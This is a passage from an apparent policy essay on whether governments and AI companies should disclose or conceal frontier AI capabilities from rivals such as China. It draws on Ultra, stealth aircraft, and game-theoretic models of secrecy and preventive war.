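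The argument for disclosure is that an informed government can reassure a rival more convincingly. In the earlier example, a denial from officials who had a 20 percent chance of knowing about a dangerous model lowered Beijing's estimate of the chance that one existed from 30 percent to 26 percent. If regular reports raised the officials' chance of knowing to 60 percent, and Beijing trusted them to answer honestly, the same denial would lower the estimate to about 15 percent.

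The present state laws would probably achieve much less than that. SB 53 lets California officials pass incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government but does not mention the internal-use summaries, and neither does the Illinois law. New York's law expressly allows its officials to share the summaries with other government bodies, so from 2027 the federal government's clearest way to get them may be through a financial regulator in New York. The summaries also exclude the lawful federal uses that would worry Beijing most, so the federal government can't use them to show that it has no secret cyberweapon.

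The penalties for lying are also small. All three state laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $1 million every eight minutes. Under the AI Act, the EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, so a rival has better reason to believe what a company tells EU regulators. But Beijing could be reassured by those reports only if it saw them or heard about them from someone it trusts.

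### Only one side reports

In principle, these laws also apply to Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the state laws as covering any major developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major developer in the world. A large Chinese company that sells access to its models in California could therefore owe the state a summary of its internal models. But the company is unlikely to send a candid account of a model it uses only in China, and California is unlikely to find out if it doesn't. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and China's rules exempt purely internal use.

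Beijing could therefore work out more about the American lead than Washington could. In the earlier example, the lead was nine months if Chinese companies held back one month of progress and zero if they held back ten. If American disclosures revealed how much American companies were holding back, and Beijing knew how much its own companies were holding back, it could calculate the true lead. Washington would still know only that the lead was between zero and nine months.

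Disclosure by American developers alone might calm Beijing, which would no longer have to guess at the worst, but Washington would still have to worry about a hidden Chinese model. The imbalance is small now because American companies mostly have to publish information about safeguards. It would grow if the law made them publish information about their models' capabilities while Chinese developers stayed silent.

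## How have states used a secret advantage without revealing it?

Even when a company reports nothing about a model, a rival may learn of it from how someone uses it. Governments have faced this problem before. Britain read German ciphers through most of the Second World War without the Germans realising, and the US Air Force operated stealth aircraft for five years before admitting it had them. Both governments gave up part of the benefit to keep the secret.

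### Ultra

From June 1941, Ultra was the British name for intelligence from enemy messages in high-grade ciphers, above all those of the German Enigma machine. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, did most of the deciphering. Ultra was useful only while the Germans trusted their machines. In February 1942, largely as a precaution, the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma used by its Atlantic submarines, and for more than ten months Bletchley could not read their messages.

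Few people outside Bletchley received the material. F. W. Winterbotham, a Royal Air Force officer in the foreign intelligence service MI6, set up Special Liaison Units at the headquarters of field commanders. Bletchley sent its reports to these units in a separate British cipher. A liaison officer handed each report to the commander, or to one of the few staff officers cleared to read it, then took it back and destroyed it. Recipients were not supposed to repeat the wording in their own orders or go anywhere the enemy might capture them. An early cover name, "Boniface", suggested that the information came from a spy. In London, Churchill kept his copies in a locked box that his private secretaries could not open.

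Before acting on a decrypted message, Allied forces needed another explanation for how they knew its contents. In the Mediterranean, Ultra often gave the routes and sailing times of convoys supplying German and Italian troops in North Africa. The British would send a reconnaissance aircraft where the convoy was sure to see it, usually without telling the crew why. When bombers or submarines arrived later, the convoy's officers blamed the aircraft. Winterbotham also told a story, which is hard to confirm, about a convoy from Naples that the British sank without having time for such a flight. They then supposedly radioed congratulations to an imaginary spy in Naples, using a cipher they expected the Germans to read.

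The British sometimes chose not to act on Ultra, their intelligence from decrypted German messages. After they sank the battleship *Bismarck* in May 1941, Ultra helped them find the supply ships that Germany had stationed in the Atlantic. The Admiralty decided to leave two of them, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, alone because losing every ship at once would look suspicious. British ships then ran into both by accident on the same day. German naval staff investigated the losses and concluded that Enigma was still safe.

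Such caution could be excessive. In 1943 the Admiralty worried that attacks on German submarines at their mid-ocean refuelling points would expose Ultra. The US Navy attacked anyway and sank several. The Germans again suspected a leak, but they kept using Enigma.

An example with invented numbers shows why both decoy flights and restraint helped. Suppose an enemy sails 20 convoys and expects ordinary reconnaissance to find 30 percent of them, or six. If the British attack nine, the enemy can blame bad luck, since ordinary reconnaissance would find nine or more about one time in nine. If the British attack 12, luck is a poor explanation, because reconnaissance would find that many only about once in 200 times. So even if the British know where all 20 convoys are, they can safely attack only about three more than the six they would have found anyway. But if the enemy has seen so many decoy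 flights that it expects reconnaissance to find 60 percent of its convoys, it would expect 12 attacks on average.

Britain's breaking of German ciphers stayed secret for almost thirty years after the war, until Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret* in 1974, shortly after a French account had appeared. Other governments had kept using similar cipher machines, which gave Britain a reason to stay silent. Britain had kept the secret from Germany during the war, but John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, passed decrypts to the Soviet Union.

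### What happened at Coventry

*The Ultra Secret* is also the main source of the famous story that Churchill sacrificed Coventry to avoid revealing that Britain could read Enigma messages. German bombers destroyed the city's centre on the night of 14 November 1940, killing more than 500 people. Readers inferred the sacrifice from Winterbotham's claim that an Enigma message had named the city that afternoon. The official history by Harry Hinsley and his colleagues, *British Intelligence in the Second World War*, rejects the story, as does *Most Secret War*, the memoir of the wartime scientist R. V. Jones.

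Analysts knew from the decrypts that a large raid, codenamed Moonlight Sonata, was coming. The decrypts also contained codewords for targets, but the analysts did not recognise the one for Coventry. A captured German airman had mentioned Coventry and Birmingham, but air intelligence gave more weight to evidence pointing to London and the south-east. On the afternoon of the raid, Churchill set out for the country but turned back because he expected the bombers over London.

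By mid-afternoon, only a few hours before the raid, the British had detected German navigation beams crossing over Coventry. The air force attacked German airfields, sent up fighters and tried to jam the beams, but the jammers were wrongly set. The documented sacrifices made to protect Ultra, the intelligence from decoded German messages, were much smaller than the loss of a city. The British left a few ships alone, wasted some flights and delayed some attacks.

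### Hiding an aircraft that the enemy has read about

A stealth aircraft's shape and materials make it hard for radar to find. In *Selective Disclosure*, a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank, Mahnken (2020) describes how the United States hid two stealth aircraft in different ways. The technology was never a complete secret. In June 1975 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Pentagon was paying companies to study a fighter that could escape enemy radar. In August 1980, during an election campaign, Defense Secretary Harold Brown shocked the programme's managers by announcing that the United States was developing stealth. He wanted to answer criticism of the cancellation of the B-1 bomber, and the stealth programme would soon need budgets that were hard to hide.

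Brown did not mention that Lockheed was already building a stealth attack aircraft, the F-117. It first flew in 1981 and entered service in October 1983 at a new $200 million base at Tonopah, Nevada. Pilots flew it only at night, and the unit kept ordinary A-7 attack jets to explain its presence there. When an F-117 crashed in California in 1986, the Air Force closed off the area, collected the wreckage and scattered pieces of an old fighter in its place.

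Secrecy also limited how the Air Force could use the F-117. According to Mahnken, the Air Force nearly sent F-117s against Libya in 1986, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not want to reveal them. The Pentagon acknowledged the aircraft on 10 November 1988, just after that year's presidential election. It released one grainy photograph and few details, and the public could not see the aircraft up close until 1990. The acknowledgment let the Air Force fly it in daylight and train with other units. F-117s flew in the invasion of Panama in 1989 and attacked heavily defended targets in Iraq in 1991. Serbian forces shot one down in 1999 and reportedly gave parts of it to Russia.

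The government hid the design of the B-2, a stealth bomber much larger than the F-117, but not the programme's existence. In October 1981 the Air Force announced that Northrop would build it and named the main subcontractors. The programme's official priorities still ranked security above performance, schedule and cost, and security added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the price. In 1986, after members of Congress complained that the Pentagon was using secrecy to avoid scrutiny, the Air Force published the total cost. The Air Force showed the bomber to the public 12 days after acknowledging the F-117. It kept guests away from the rear, where the engine exhausts were, but *Aviation Week* photographed the exhausts from a hired plane.

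| | F-117 | B-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full development begins | November 1978 | October 1981 |
| Government admits the programme exists | November 1988 | October 1981 |
| First flight | 1981 | July 1989 |
| Enters full service | October 1983 | 1997 |
| First combat | December 1989 | 1999 |
| Enemy obtains wreckage | 1999 | None known |

It made sense to disclose the B-2 but hide the F-117. A plan for 132 B-2 bombers was too expensive to hide from Congress, and the plane was supposed to deter nuclear war, which it could only do if Moscow knew about it. Ronald Reagan's science adviser George Keyworth said, "There's no deterrence in a black program." The F-117 was more useful as a surprise against air defences.

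Moscow knew that stealth was coming but could do little about it. American intelligence estimated in 1985 that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable for at least another decade. The Americans could be fairly confident of this because Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, had been spying for them since 1977. Green and Long (2017) add in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that the United States apparently fed Soviet spies misleading technical details while letting them learn that stealth worked. By 1988 the CIA had seen no sign of a Soviet system that could counter stealth.

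### When a state gains by telling

The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long developed a general theory of when states reveal clandestine capabilities, which rely on weaknesses that the adversary could repair. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it. But if the United States can disable North Korean missiles through a software flaw, as press reports have alleged, it may lose that ability completely once North Korea finds the flaw.

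Green and Long (2020) describe the resulting trade-off in *Conceal or Reveal?*. A state that signals a secret capability may deter the adversary, reassure allies or discourage the adversary from competing at all, but the capability becomes less effective in war if the adversary adapts. Keeping the capability secret preserves its value in war, but it can't influence an adversary that doesn't know about it. Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states would keep such capabilities secret. Green and Long argue that signalling can benefit a state in a long peacetime competition, depending on two variables.

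Whether a state reveals or conceals a secret capability depends on how unique the capability is and how well the state expects the adversary to respond. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it has, or could develop, other ways to do the same job, because it then loses less when the adversary adapts. If it has only one way, it is more likely to conceal it. A state is also more likely to reveal a capability if the adversary would need a long time to find a countermeasure or might never find one, and more likely to conceal it if a fix would be quick and cheap.

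| | Adversary can respond quickly | Adversary would respond slowly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| State has no substitute | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| State has other ways to do the job | Depends on the case | Signal |

Green and Long's earlier article gives an example of each clear case. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an American programme from the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military communications, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to keep the programme secret. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio traffic from Soviet air defences to show that Moscow was lying. Listening to low-level voice radio was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist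 an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

A simple inequality captures the choice. Let *V* be the military value of the capability, *u* the share of that value the state could not replace by other means, *r* the probability that the adversary adapts after a signal, and *G* the political gain from signalling. The state should signal if

*G* > *r* × *u* × *V*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *V* is 100, *u* is 0.9 and *G* is 20. If the adversary is likely to adapt (*r* = 0.8), the expected loss is 72, which is more than *G*, so the state should keep quiet. At *r* = 0.2 the loss falls to 18, which is less than *G*, so the state should signal. A real government would struggle to estimate any of these values.

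### Submarines, before and after the spies

Green and Long's main evidence is the American effort to track Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles. A nuclear submarine's machinery makes constant noise. CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* describes how the US Navy discovered this in exercises with its own submarines, then made them quieter and built a network of seabed listening devices off American coasts and at narrow passages between the Soviet Union and the open ocean.

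In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast, Long explains how the two variables worked in the 1960s. American officials thought that tracking Soviet submarines gave them a warning of major war that they could not easily get any other way. They also expected the Soviets to fix the problem without much trouble if they learned about it, so the United States kept very quiet about the tracking.

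John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s, gave the secret away. The Soviet Union built much longer-range missiles and kept its submarines closer to home, where its own forces could protect them. This supports the theory's premise, since the Soviets did adapt and the United States needed years to recover part of what it lost. However, Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, writes that the new missiles also let the Soviet navy indulge its "longstanding preference for defense". The navy might have moved in that direction even without Walker, though perhaps more slowly.

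By the 1980s the United States could again threaten these Soviet submarines, and its admirals said so openly, including in testimony to Congress. Long says the admirals had become confident that the Soviets would find it very hard to build truly quiet submarines, even if they knew a lot about American methods. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that American military and industrial strength was too great to match.

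The case fits the theory well, but Long treats it mainly as a test of how the adversary's expected response matters, and he does not say that tracking had become less unique by the 1980s. It is also a single rivalry, in which the United States had unusually good intelligence about what the other side could build. A government that misjudges what its rival can build could follow the same advice and lose the capability.

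Long sees little point in revealing a capability during a crisis unless the state can make the political gain permanent, because the adversary can otherwise back down, repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, is more favourable to revealing capabilities in a crisis and lists three reasons to do so: to avoid direct military action, to reduce the risk in brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

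### The rival might copy it

A rival that learns about a capability can also copy it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog wrote about the risks of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states, in a reply to Green and Long that was published with a response (Allison, Herzog and colleagues 2020, *Correspondence*). A capability that is hard to counter may still be easy to imitate, so a state deciding whether to reveal one also has to consider the harm that the rival, or anyone else watching, could do with its own version.

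This danger is larger for AI than for submarines. A country that hears about quiet submarines still needs shipyards and decades of experience to build them. With AI, news that something is possible can be enough to prompt a rival to try it, as rumours about the Millennium problems did with OpenAI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) raises the concern that commercial AI could spread expertise that weapons programmes once had to get from skilled people. Companies train models to be good at mathematics, coding and science in general because that sells, and some of this skill carries over to weapons design even if no customer asks for it.

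Holmes suggests limiting both kinds of loss by showing what a weapon can do while hiding how it does it. For instance, a navy could demonstrate that it can hit ships at a certain distance but keep the technical data secret. OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same when they published proofs from unreleased models but kept their training methods secret.

Mahnken sees disclosure as a way to steer a rival as well as to impress it. Concealing a capability delays the rival's response, while revealing it can provoke the rival into wasting money. The Soviet Union built an expensive interceptor and an expensive anti-aircraft missile largely to stop fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which never entered service. Mahnken's criteria for disclosure include how quickly and cheaply the rival can counter the capability, as Green and Long's theory would suggest, but also how important the rival thinks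 it is, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, and how soon the owner can take the next step. A state with something better on the way has less to lose by revealing what it has now. That applies well to an AI developer, which often has a successor in training by the time it releases a model.

States can also bluff about an advantage, which is riskier. In the 1980s the Pentagon planned to mislead Moscow about an American missile defence test by blowing up the target if the interceptor merely came close. In the first three tests, the interceptor missed by too much for the deception to work. For the fourth, officials removed the explosive but illuminated the target to make it easier to find, and then announced a success. The Pentagon dropped the deception partly because Soviet discovery of a bluff would have cast doubt on American technology in general. A company could similarly exaggerate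 what an unreleased model can do, but it couldn't fake a mathematical proof that anyone can check.

### Four uses of an internal model

How long a state can benefit from a hidden model depends on how the state uses it. The table lists these uses from least to most revealing.

| Use | What a rival might notice | How the rival could respond | What the theory favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Little except faster progress | Copy the methods | Admitting the gain, hiding the method |
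| Code-breaking | Nothing until somebody acts on a message | Change its ciphers | Concealing |
| Cyber operations | Intrusions, if its defenders detect them | Patch the flaws | Concealing, unless new flaws are easy to find |
| Military use | Exercises, equipment and trained crews | Change weapons and tactics, often over years | Showing the effect, hiding the details |

**Automated AI research** hardly needs a cover story, because the model never has to access a foreign network and the company can present the eventual result, a better model, as ordinary progress. Outsiders can easily find a data centre, but not the research inside it. Allison and Herzog describe a similar problem with nuclear weapons, where producing the fissile material takes large plants that outsiders can find, but the final assembly can happen in a small laboratory.

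Using a model to speed up research is not, strictly speaking, a clandestine capability, because there is no weakness for the rival to repair. If Beijing learned that a model was doubling the speed of an American company's research, the company would still be working twice as fast. By Green and Long's logic, the company loses little by disclosing the speedup, and OpenAI did publish figures on how much work its agents were doing. The company still has a reason to keep quiet about how the agents do the work, because rivals could copy it. Beijing could also respond by trying to steal the model or sabotage the project, and a theory about adversaries who repair weaknesses is of little help in predicting that.

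**Code-breaking** is closest to Ultra. A government can collect encrypted messages and read them on its own computers without the sender knowing. It risks exposure when it acts on what it reads, for example by moving a ship, arresting an agent or changing its position in a negotiation. It would then need a cover story, such as a satellite pass or a plausible human source, just as the Allies used reconnaissance aircraft to hide Ultra. Mahnken counts code-breaking among the most heavily protected secrets because a rival can counter it quickly.

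A rival that changes its ciphers protects its future messages, but not those already recorded. A government that had stored years of traffic could therefore lose access to new messages and still have a great deal left to read. Replacing ciphers throughout a country also takes years, although the most important military links could change much sooner. A government can keep the secret only while the developer cooperates, and Anthropic has already written publicly about its model's findings on encryption.

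Cyber operations leave more traces because the attacker has to enter somebody else's system. Defenders may notice unusual traffic, recover the attacker's tools and fix the flaw the attacker used. Knowledge of a single flaw that defenders haven't found is the kind of capability Green and Long would expect a state to hide.

A state with a model that can find new software flaws on demand could use one flaw openly, perhaps as a warning, because it could find others to replace it. It could still keep the model's real ability hidden. This only works while the rival lacks a comparable model. A rival with one can search its own software and repair many flaws at once, which could quickly shrink the attacker's reserve. A pattern of unusually skilful attacks may also lead the rival to suspect that a new model is behind them.

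**Military use** reveals the most, because forces have to train with whatever they will fight with. Holmes warns that a weapon kept completely secret is likely to disappoint in battle if nobody has practised with it. In the 1860s the French army developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy that its troops had little chance to learn how to use it, and the gun made little difference in the war of 1870 against Prussia. A model that coordinates thousands of drones would need drones, radio links, exercises and operators, many of which a rival could observe. A model that only advises a few planners would be much easier to hide, so a government could get quite a lot of military benefit from a model's advice before using it with equipment that might reveal it.

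### Where the comparison fails

Companies own internal AI models. Lockheed and Northrop were also private companies when they built secret aircraft, but the Air Force was their customer and decided what they could say. Ernest Herold, a former NATO official and IBM executive who appeared on International Security's podcast, argues that defence contractors guard secrets because they want governments to keep buying from them. He adds that technology companies are less inclined to secrecy but learn quickly when they work for defence ministries. However, War on the Rocks has published criticism of newer defence companies for oversharing in ways that may undermine deterrence. OpenAI and Anthropic also have investors, researchers and paying customers to impress.

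Governments sometimes reveal secrets too, as Brown's announcement in 1980 showed. But Brown could weigh the military harm of a disclosure, even if politics influenced him. The head of an AI company may not know what the armed forces or intelligence agencies are doing with the company's models, and so may not know how a blog post would harm their work.

Thousands of employees know something about the unreleased models inside their companies. Groups that large have kept secrets before. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park by early 1945, and the public learned almost nothing about their work for decades. But most of them saw only a small part of it, and they had signed the Official Secrets Act during a war that threatened their own country. AI researchers can leave for a competitor, and some have already described unreleased models to journalists. Spying also happened under much stricter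 rules than AI companies have. Bletchley had a Soviet spy, and in 1984 the FBI arrested a Northrop engineer for trying to sell information about the B-2 to Moscow.

Ultra stayed secret because German investigators kept concluding that nobody could be reading Enigma, even after losses that should have worried them more. The biggest difference with frontier AI is that no competent intelligence service would make that mistake, because the companies openly say they have better models than they sell. An AI developer's position is closer to the Air Force's after 1980, when Moscow knew that the United States was working on stealth aircraft but did not know how well the technology worked or that some of the planes were already flying. The developer can still hide how good a model is, how it works and what the government does with it.

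A secret lead in AI will also probably end sooner. The Soviet Union needed many years to counter stealth, but competing AI developers have recently matched one another within days or months. If a government saved a hidden model for a war five years away, as the Air Force saved the F-117 in 1986, its rival would probably have something at least as good by then. The government therefore has more reason to use the model early, which risks revealing it.

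## Does hiding a build-up make a preventive attack less likely?

Hiding a build-up makes a preventive attack less likely if the rival doesn't suspect the build-up. A rival that knows a build-up is possible may attack without having seen one, and may hit a country that wasn't building anything. If an attack would do the rival more harm than it could prevent, the rival won't attack whether or not it can see a build-up, so secrecy makes no difference.

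These conclusions come largely from work by two Yale political scientists, Debs and Monteiro. Their *Known Unknowns* (2014) uses game theory to study changes in the balance of power that a state causes by deciding to arm. Earlier theories of preventive war mostly dealt with changes caused by economic growth. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, points out that Japan and Germany grew fast in the 1980s without the United States treating them as security threats, because neither chose to build a powerful military. Iran, by contrast, could transform its position by building a nuclear weapon even if its economy were shrinking. A rival can do little to deter economic growth, but it may be able to deter a state from arming, because weapons take time to build and the rival can strike before they are ready.

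### How the game works

Two states divide something they both want, such as territory or influence, in each of two periods. One state, the target, secretly decides whether to invest in a new military capability, which costs *k* and is ready in the second period. If the target invests, the other state, the deterrer, sees a clear sign of it with detection probability *p*. If the target doesn't invest, there is no sign.

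The deterrer then either attacks, which stops any build-up, or offers the target a share. In the second period the two states bargain again, and a target with the new capability gets a larger share because it would do better in a war. Let *D* be the value of this gain, discounted because it comes later; the deterrer loses the same amount. Let *c* be the cost of a preventive war. Because the deterrer makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, it never has to give the target more than the target could get by fighting. It therefore keeps everything saved by avoiding war, and bears all of *c* if it attacks.

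If the deterrer can see everything, there is no war. When *D* is greater than *c*, the deterrer would attack any target that invested. The target would lose *k* and gain nothing, so it doesn't invest, and the deterrer has no reason to attack. When *c* is greater than *D*, the deterrer prefers to accept the build-up, and the target can invest if the gain is worth it.

Peace is also possible with some secrecy. If the deterrer attacks only when it sees a sign of investment, a target that invests escapes detection with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected gain is (1 − *p*)*D*. If this is no more than *k*, the target has no reason to invest. Debs and Monteiro (2013) prove in an online appendix that the target then stays unarmed and the deterrer does not attack.

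The danger begins when (1 − *p*)*D* is greater than *k* and *D* is greater than *c*. If the deterrer attacked only on a clear sign, the target would risk investing. But if the target always invested, the deterrer would attack even without a sign, which would make investing pointless. If the target therefore stopped investing, the deterrer would stop attacking without a sign, and the target would again have reason to invest. In the only stable outcome, both states act unpredictably, each with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two choices.

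Let *r* be the probability that the deterrer stays peaceful after seeing no sign. A target that invests gains *D* only if it escapes detection and the deterrer then stays peaceful. It is indifferent about investing when (1 − *p*)*rD* = *k*, which gives

*r*\* = *k* / ((1 − *p*)*D*).

Now let *q* be the probability that the target invests. When the deterrer sees no sign, the chance that a build-up is nevertheless under way is *q*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *qp*). An attack would save the deterrer this chance multiplied by *D*, and would cost *c*. The deterrer is indifferent when the chance equals *c*/*D*, which gives

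*q*\* = 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*D*/*c*).

An attack happens unless there is no sign and the deterrer also stays peaceful, so its overall probability is 1 − (1 − *q*\**p*)*r*\*.

Governments don't decide at random whether to go to war, but such odds can also describe states that make firm decisions without being quite sure of each other's costs and benefits. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) explains this for a similar game.

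### A worked example

With the invented values *D* = 0.4, *c* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.1, the gain is worth the investment and an attack is worth its cost. The formulas give these results:

| Detection probability *p* | Target invests (*q*\*) | Deterrer stays peaceful if it sees no sign (*r*\*) | Probability of an attack | Share of attacks on a target that had not invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% |
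| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 6% |
| 0.75 or more | 0 | 1 | 0 | No attacks |

At *p* = 0.5, for example, the target invests two-thirds of the time and the deterrer notices half of those build-ups, so it attacks on a clear sign in one-third of all cases. In the other two-thirds it sees nothing and attacks half the time, which brings the total chance of an attack to two-thirds. Half of the attacks made without a sign, or a quarter of all attacks, hit a target that had built nothing.

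Partial visibility does little to prevent war until it reaches the threshold. Raising the detection probability from zero to 0.7 lowers the probability of an attack only from 75 to 62 percent, but raising it by another 0.05 lowers the probability of an attack to zero. Below the threshold, better monitoring makes seeing no sign of a build-up more reassuring, so the deterrer attacks less often on suspicion. But the target responds by investing more often, and the deterrer then catches it more often. The two states' combined losses from war and investment are 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.20 when the deterrer can see nothing, and still 0.20 when it notices 70 percent of build-ups.

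Better detection benefits a target that isn't building anything. Its risk of attack is 1 − *r*\*, which falls from 75 percent at a detection probability of *p* = 0 to 17 percent at *p* = 0.7. For a target that does build, the risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)*r*\*, which simplifies to 1 − *k*/*D*, or 75 percent at every detection probability below the threshold. Better hiding therefore doesn't protect a builder, because the deterrer attacks more often on suspicion when it is less likely to detect a build-up.

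On average, the target gains nothing from secrecy either. A target that invests gets away with it a quarter of the time and then gains 0.4, so its expected gain is 0.1, which equals its investment. The deterrer does no better than if it had gone to war. Spaniel, a political scientist, notes that the target doesn't gain what the deterrer loses because fighting and arming waste it.

The game makes secrecy look better than it is in one respect, because it assumes an attack leaves the target no worse off than an ordinary peace settlement would, apart from the wasted investment. Real countries lose more when they are attacked. If an attack also reduced the target's payoff by 0.2, the target would lose 0.15 on average at *p* = 0, whether it built or not. But it would also be easier to deter from building, so a detection probability of 0.5 would be enough to keep the peace. Such a target would be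 better off if its rival could see what it was doing.

### Why states hide their strength anyway

The target would often do better if it could prove that it was not arming. But once the deterrer trusted the target, the target would be tempted to arm in secret. The two states end up in a dangerous position even though each acts sensibly given what it expects of the other.

Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, find the same problem when both sides can arm. In their models, two states start with no secrets, build up their forces and then bargain. In a large class of these models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. This would explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy and often disagree about which of them is stronger.

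If everyone expected a state to arm and a peaceful settlement to follow, the state could secretly save the money and still collect the settlement. If everyone expected it not to arm, it could arm in secret and take advantage of an unprepared opponent. Neither expectation can last, so the states remain uncertain about each other and sometimes fight. Meirowitz and Sartori show that this risk can't be avoided in their models. As Meirowitz and colleagues point out, their result doesn't compare ways of managing the risk.

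Meirowitz and colleagues make such a comparison and find that direct peace talks can backfire. For any given level of arms, talks reduce the chance of war. But when states expect talks to prevent war, they see arming as less dangerous and arm more, so war can become more frequent overall. Better monitoring below the threshold in Debs and Monteiro's game also increases arming, though the probability of war still falls slightly. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether spying or inspections would lead to more or less conflict in their model.

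Hiding a build-up can also help a state militarily, because an opponent that misjudges its forces may choose the wrong strategy against them. Lindsey (2018), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that this advantage can outweigh what a state could win in negotiations by revealing its strength. Both strong and weak states may therefore mislead their opponents. Debs and Monteiro's game leaves this benefit out, so their result that secrecy gains the target nothing may not hold for a capability that depends on surprise, such as the ability to exploit an unknown flaw in an opponent's air defence software. However, the benefit comes only if there is a war, so it is of little use to a government that wants to avoid an attack.

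### A rival that can wait or pay

A real rival can look more than once before deciding whether to attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches another's nuclear programme over time and waits to attack until the bomb seems close. The watcher may be too late, or may attack a programme less advanced than it thought. According to the fuller abstract posted by the Rising Powers Initiative, Bas and Coe find that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explain most of what happened between states seeking nuclear weapons and those that might have attacked them.

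That finding supports the case for secrecy better than Debs and Monteiro's game does. If rivals wait for a programme to look nearly finished, a state that hides its progress may finish before anyone attacks. Hiding progress is still risky, because the state cannot control how its rival interprets ambiguous evidence. Bas and Coe also warn that better monitoring can encourage states to seek nuclear weapons.

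A deterrer could also pay the target not to build. Spaniel points out that a target which expects to gain from a new weapon will agree not to build it in return for slightly less than that gain, because the target also saves the cost of building. This can work even if the deterrer can't see what the target is doing, provided the payment costs the deterrer less than a war would.

Debs and Monteiro examine such payments in a version of their game that continues indefinitely. Here an attack only delays the target, by *N* further periods, and *D* is the gain in each period. When both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, a peaceful deal is possible if

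(1 − *p*)*D* ≤ *c* / (*N* + 1).

The left side is roughly what the deterrer would have to pay per period, and the right side is what an attack costs per period of build-up prevented. If *D* is 0.03 and an attack costs 0.02 per period, the deterrer needs to notice at least a third of build-ups. Partial visibility is therefore more useful to states that can make lasting deals. A hard-to-watch target can also sometimes get a larger payment because of its secrecy, but if it asks for too much, the deterrer will prefer to attack.

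### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The US government feared that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq had no active programme. Debs and Monteiro call the war "mistaken", meaning that the United States attacked a state that had not invested in a build-up.

Debs and Monteiro use the quantities in their game to explain the timing of the war and the choice of Iraq. American military dominance after the Cold War lowered the cost of a preventive war and gave a hostile state more to gain from such weapons. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the consequences of a hostile state getting them look worse, and left officials less confident that they would notice a programme in time. In the game's terms, *c* fell, *D* rose and *p* fell. The choice fell on Iraq because Iran and North Korea could have made a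 war much more costly for the United States and its allies.

The main objection is that Washington was certain. The political scientist David Lake replied in The Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, that everyone in the administration was "absolutely convinced" Iraq was developing such weapons. He also thinks Saddam kept his capabilities unclear partly to deter Iran and a possible revolt by Iraq's Shia majority, which a two-state game leaves out. American planners also ignored what it would cost to govern Iraq after the invasion. Lake (2010) had already argued in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* that Washington and Baghdad had both deluded themselves.

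Debs and Monteiro answered that officials were not sure Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out or count on catching a later attempt. They accept that misperception and Saddam's other audiences contributed to the war, and argue only that a war could have happened without either.

How certain the officials were may matter less than it seems. In the game, the deterrer attacks if it thinks the probability of a hidden build-up is greater than *c*/*D*. If Washington expected a war to do it only a tenth of the harm that an armed Iraq would, a suspicion of just over 10 percent was enough. Saddam's ambiguity did not protect him, whether officials were 30 or 95 percent sure. Lake's point about planning is a more serious objection, because it suggests that Washington badly underestimated *c*. A preventive attack becomes possible when a government believes the attack will do it little harm, even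 if that belief is wrong.

More openness probably would not have prevented the invasion of Iraq either. Spaniel notes that Saddam had begun to cooperate by mid-February 2003, with 100,000 American troops in Kuwait. Hans Blix, who led the United Nations inspectors, later recalled that Iraqi officials had become "almost frantic" in handing over material. The United States invaded anyway, and Spaniel concludes that a lack of information did not cause the war. Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix's reports at the time were ambiguous and that Washington may have feared a future weapons programme even if it believed Iraq had none in March. If they are right, a few weeks of openness under threat can't replace a lasting way to check for weapons programmes.

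The Iraq war is weak evidence for the theory. Lake notes that Debs and Monteiro based the theory on this war, so the war can't also test it independently.

### What changes when the build-up is AI

Debs and Monteiro wrote about weapons programmes. Applying their game to frontier models means changing some of its assumptions, and they have not drawn the conclusions below.

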